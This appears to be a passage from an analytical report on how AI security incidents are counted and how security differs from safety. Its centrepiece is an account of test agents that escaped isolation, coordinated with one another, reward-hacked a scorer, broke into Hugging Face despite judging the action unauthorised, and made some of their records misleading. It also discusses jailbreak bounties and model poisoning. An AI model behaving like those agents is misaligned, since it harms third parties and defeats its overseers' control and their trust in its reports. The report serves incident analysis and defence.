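Researchers also disagree about what counts as one attack. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, two coders independently identified 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 appeared in both lists. They agreed on the main class of 79 per cent of these shared attacks, with a kappa of 0.75. Coders can thus achieve a good kappa despite serious disagreement about which attacks to record, because kappa covers only the attacks that both found. Even with the same definitions, their totals will differ if one counts an injection and the resulting data theft as two attacks and the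 other counts them as one.

### What the counts leave out

Disclosure rules keep some attacks out of public records. A jailbreak of ChatGPT gets no CVE number under OpenAI's policy, and a flaw in a company's private assistant won't appear in GitHub's advisories. Published flaws are often ones that researchers had a reason to look for, such as a reward or a publication, so a large number of them in one product may mean that many people examined it.

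Victims also do not always share details of attacks. One person declined to take part in the 2022 survey, citing confidentiality, and some who reported a circumvention gave no usable details. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues note in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) that there were still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents.

The contents of public incident databases depend on where their editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Some had happened before that period. Atherton had been searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for missed cases, so a rise in recorded incidents from that region would partly reflect his searches.

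The difficulty of detecting some attacks may be the largest source of bias. A poisoned model can behave normally until it meets its trigger, and someone copying a model by sending queries can look like a busy customer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that there are still no clear ways to detect model theft, manipulated inputs and attacks on model integrity, or to identify who is responsible.

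Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 prompt injections and 100 poisonings in a year. Victims notice 30 per cent of the injections but only 1 per cent of the poisonings, and publicly report a tenth of the attacks they notice.

published injections = 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 30

published poisonings = 100 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1

Injections are ten times as common as poisoning in this example but appear 300 times as often in the records. In most years the records would contain no poisoning. OWASP's "defense effect" explains a low count differently, on the assumption that the attacks failed.

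### The case for listing attacks not yet seen

A framework limited to observed attacks would leave out those that victims can't detect, and it would warn people late. According to OWASP's Steve Wilson, prompt injection was still theoretical when the first list ranked it, and developers who acted on the warning had time to limit their assistants' permissions. Some precautions are hard to add afterwards. A company that kept no record of where its training data came from can't easily reconstruct one once it suspects poisoning.

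Attackers also change their methods. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker picks the easiest way to reach a goal. If defenders block cropped and blurred phishing pages, attackers may find gradient-based attacks worth the effort, and earlier research on those attacks will then help defenders.

The same economic argument counts against treating every entry as equally urgent, because money spent on an unlikely attack isn't available for a likely one. *A No-Defense Defense* makes this point about intrusion detection, where most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little return. A company that uses adversarial training might also accept more mistakes every day to stop an attack that never comes. A small company that uses Flowise would do better to install the patch first.

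A list can include attacks that nobody has observed without misleading readers if it states the evidence for each. ATLAS's maturity levels partly do this by separating techniques that criminals have used from those that researchers have only demonstrated. They would be more useful if they also showed whether a victim would probably notice the attack. If attackers were tricking a shop's assistant into paying fraudulent refunds, the shop would eventually notice the losses in its accounts, so years without a case would be a reason to spend less on that threat. Years without a known backdoor would be a much weaker reason to stop checking where models come from, because a victim might not notice one.

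## Where security ends and safety begins

Two of the eight incidents in OWASP's round-up for early 2026 had no known attacker. In one, an agent deleted a user's emails, and in the other, an agent exposed data inside Meta. Whether such events belong in a security framework depends on how the framework separates security from safety.

Security usually covers harm caused by an adversary, and safety covers harm from failure or misuse. If a stranger's email tricks a shop's AI assistant into paying a refund, that is a security problem. If the assistant misreads the refund policy and pays a customer who isn't owed one, that is a safety problem. Misuse is harder to place. A customer who gets the assistant to write phishing emails is acting deliberately, like an attacker, but the victims are the people who receive the emails, not the shop.

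The shop loses the same amount in the first two cases, and its 50-euro cap limits both losses. The right fix still depends on the cause. A clearer refund policy might prevent the second loss but would do little against an attacker who can keep rewording the email.

### How the frameworks divide them

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and colleagues, divides failures by intent. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces an unsafe result by itself. A classifier's misreading of a road sign is therefore an intentional failure if an attacker's stickers caused it, but an unintentional one if fog did. The unintentional failures include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

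Other frameworks are less consistent. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, but includes misuse and "misaligned outputs". It also lists safety, along with security and privacy, as something attackers can compromise. OWASP's list for language models includes misinformation, which often involves no attacker. The Chinese documents use one word, *anquan*, for both security and safety.

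### Jailbreaks as a test case

A jailbreak has an adversary, the user, but like other misuse it does not fit well under confidentiality, integrity or availability. Classifying it as an integrity failure because the model no longer behaves as its developer intended would make every unwanted answer to a determined user a security flaw.

Bug bounties show how developers have handled this in practice. Their terms change often, so the dates below matter.

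| Developer | Rule on jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The general bounty opened in April 2023 and excluded jailbreaks. In July 2025 a separate programme offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. |
| Anthropic | A programme announced in August 2024 offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. A programme in May 2025 offered up to $25,000. |
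| Google | The AI bounty announced in October 2025 excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report bad content through the product itself. |

A universal jailbreak is a method that works on many forbidden questions. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for these because they reveal a general failure of a safeguard, whereas one bad answer may reveal very little. It is also reasonable that Google excluded content problems from its bounty, since a bounty rewards individual reports and fixing content problems usually requires looking at patterns across many conversations.

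A jailbreak can be a content problem, a vulnerability or both, depending on what it allows. One that only produces an insulting poem is a matter for content policy. A prompt that reliably gets past the safeguards on weapons information deserves the same urgency as a serious software flaw, even if it never gets a CVE number. A jailbreak that lets a user operate tools without authorization is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

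### The Hugging Face incident

Jailbreaks have a human attacker, but AI agents can also cause security breaches without one. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and, mainly, a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and to get online. They then used publicly exposed login credentials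 and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

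Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the test's published description and expected the automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

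OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, although it also describes the agents' attempts to understand the scorer. But METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly about the scorer, not about stealing answers. On either account, the behaviour was reward hacking, which Microsoft's 2019 document classes as unintentional.

"Unintentional" describes OpenAI's position well but the agents' behaviour poorly. Some agents continued after acknowledging in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. METR also found that agents had made some of their own records misleading in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

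METR's report is valuable because OpenAI is otherwise the main source on its own failure, but the investigation was limited. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR estimates was worth about $400,000.

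### Which framework had a category for it

| Framework | Closest entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's failure modes | reward hacking | the break-in at another company |
| NIST's taxonomy | none | any failure without an attacker |
| ATLAS and ATT&CK | steps of an intrusion, such as using stolen credentials | why the agents attacked |
| CWE and CVE | the software flaws that the agents exploited | the agents' behaviour |
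| OWASP's list for agents | ASI10, rogue agents | how the victim should respond |

ASI10 fits the incident best. OWASP published it seven months earlier, and the misalignment, concealment and self-directed action that Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention all occurred. *OWASP ASI10 Explained*, a guide from the security auditing company Zealynx, also names reward hacking.

But ASI10 (Rogue Agents) was useful only to OpenAI, which ran the agents. Hugging Face faced an intrusion, and ATT&CK describes intrusions in much more detail than ASI10 does.

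Using ATLAS or ATT&CK this way means treating the agents as the adversary. That is awkward in ATLAS because the models were the attackers here, while MITRE defines the tactic AI Model Access as an adversary's attempt to gain access to an AI model.

The question also matters under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which counts a vulnerability as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. The duty to report such vulnerabilities began only in September 2026, but if a similar incident happened now, a manufacturer could argue that software is not a malicious actor if nobody told it to attack. Regulators should reject that reading, because the manufacturer's other customers are exposed to the same flaw no matter who found it.

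Some frameworks have changed since July. The September edition of China's framework covers models that break out of test environments, which closely matches the incident, and the US agencies' October practices cover rogue agents. ATT&CK version 20 also came out in October, but the two campaigns MITRE highlights in its summary are the Mexican breach and attacks on American water utilities. NIST had not revised its taxonomy by mid-November.

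### The case for keeping the fields apart

Lin, Sun and Shroff argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) for precise boundaries between the two fields, while accepting that a failure in one can cause a failure in the other. Boundaries are useful in practice because they make duties clear. If an intruder is using stolen passwords, someone has to revoke them within minutes, without first working out what the intruder wanted. Security teams also have established methods, such as penetration tests, patches and disclosure rules, whereas no equivalent procedure reliably removes a model's tendency to cheat.

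Another reason to separate security from safety is focus. A list that includes biased answers, invented court cases, stolen models and fraudulent refunds gives a small security team little idea of what to do first. China's single score for generative AI has a similar drawback because it mixes privacy with politics.

OpenAI's response partly supports separating security from safety. Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Better isolation of the test environment is a security measure, while training agents to stop when a task is impossible is an alignment measure. Either one alone would leave a serious gap, because agents may find another way out of the test environment and the training may not work every time.

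### The case for joining them

Qi, Huang, Zeng and colleagues take the other side in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). They want anyone managing AI risk to use the perspectives of both fields, though they don't propose merging the fields. The months before the Hugging Face break-in illustrate the reason for using both.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and according to OpenAI the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, responders found signs of a break-in. They revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

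The responders did much of what a security team should do after a break-in. Shutting out a human intruder removes that person's access, but OpenAI restarted the source of the attack. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication. It doesn't blame a division between security and alignment staff, so the episode can't prove that a joint team would have stopped the attack. Still, information about the agents' behaviour would have changed what counted as a complete repair.

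Security and safety failures can also share a cause. In one case, an agent stopped because its planned action seemed unauthorised, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. This closely resembles indirect prompt injection, except that no person wrote the instruction. An attacker able to post on that board could probably have exploited the same weakness. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help with both problems, though it hasn't published results showing how much.

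Security and safety controls also overlap. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This monitoring claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved the system knowing about this incident, and the next one may look different.

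Scale is perhaps the strongest reason to bring security thinking into safety. Safety testers often measure how frequently a system fails in ordinary use, while security testers look for the worst case because an attacker will repeat whatever works. When many agents run and can share what they find, a rare failure has much the same effect as a persistent attacker. If an agent escapes its test environment in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 independent runs is about 86 per cent. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and once some of them could communicate, one agent's discovery became available to the others.

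Others think neither label identifies the main problem. Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, blames how the organisation managed its systems. Forrester, in *An AI Security Facepalm*, argues that intent matters more than technique, since the models were only trying to pass a test. The models' intent made little difference to Hugging Face, whose credentials were exposed regardless, but it matters more to OpenAI, which has to prevent a similar incident.

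An investigation therefore has to cover both how the agents got in and why they tried. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether an agent deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. An ordinary break-in report does not cover the last question. Incident databases could make room for it without merging security and safety, by recording who or what directed an attack (an outsider, a user or nobody) separately from the method and the harm.
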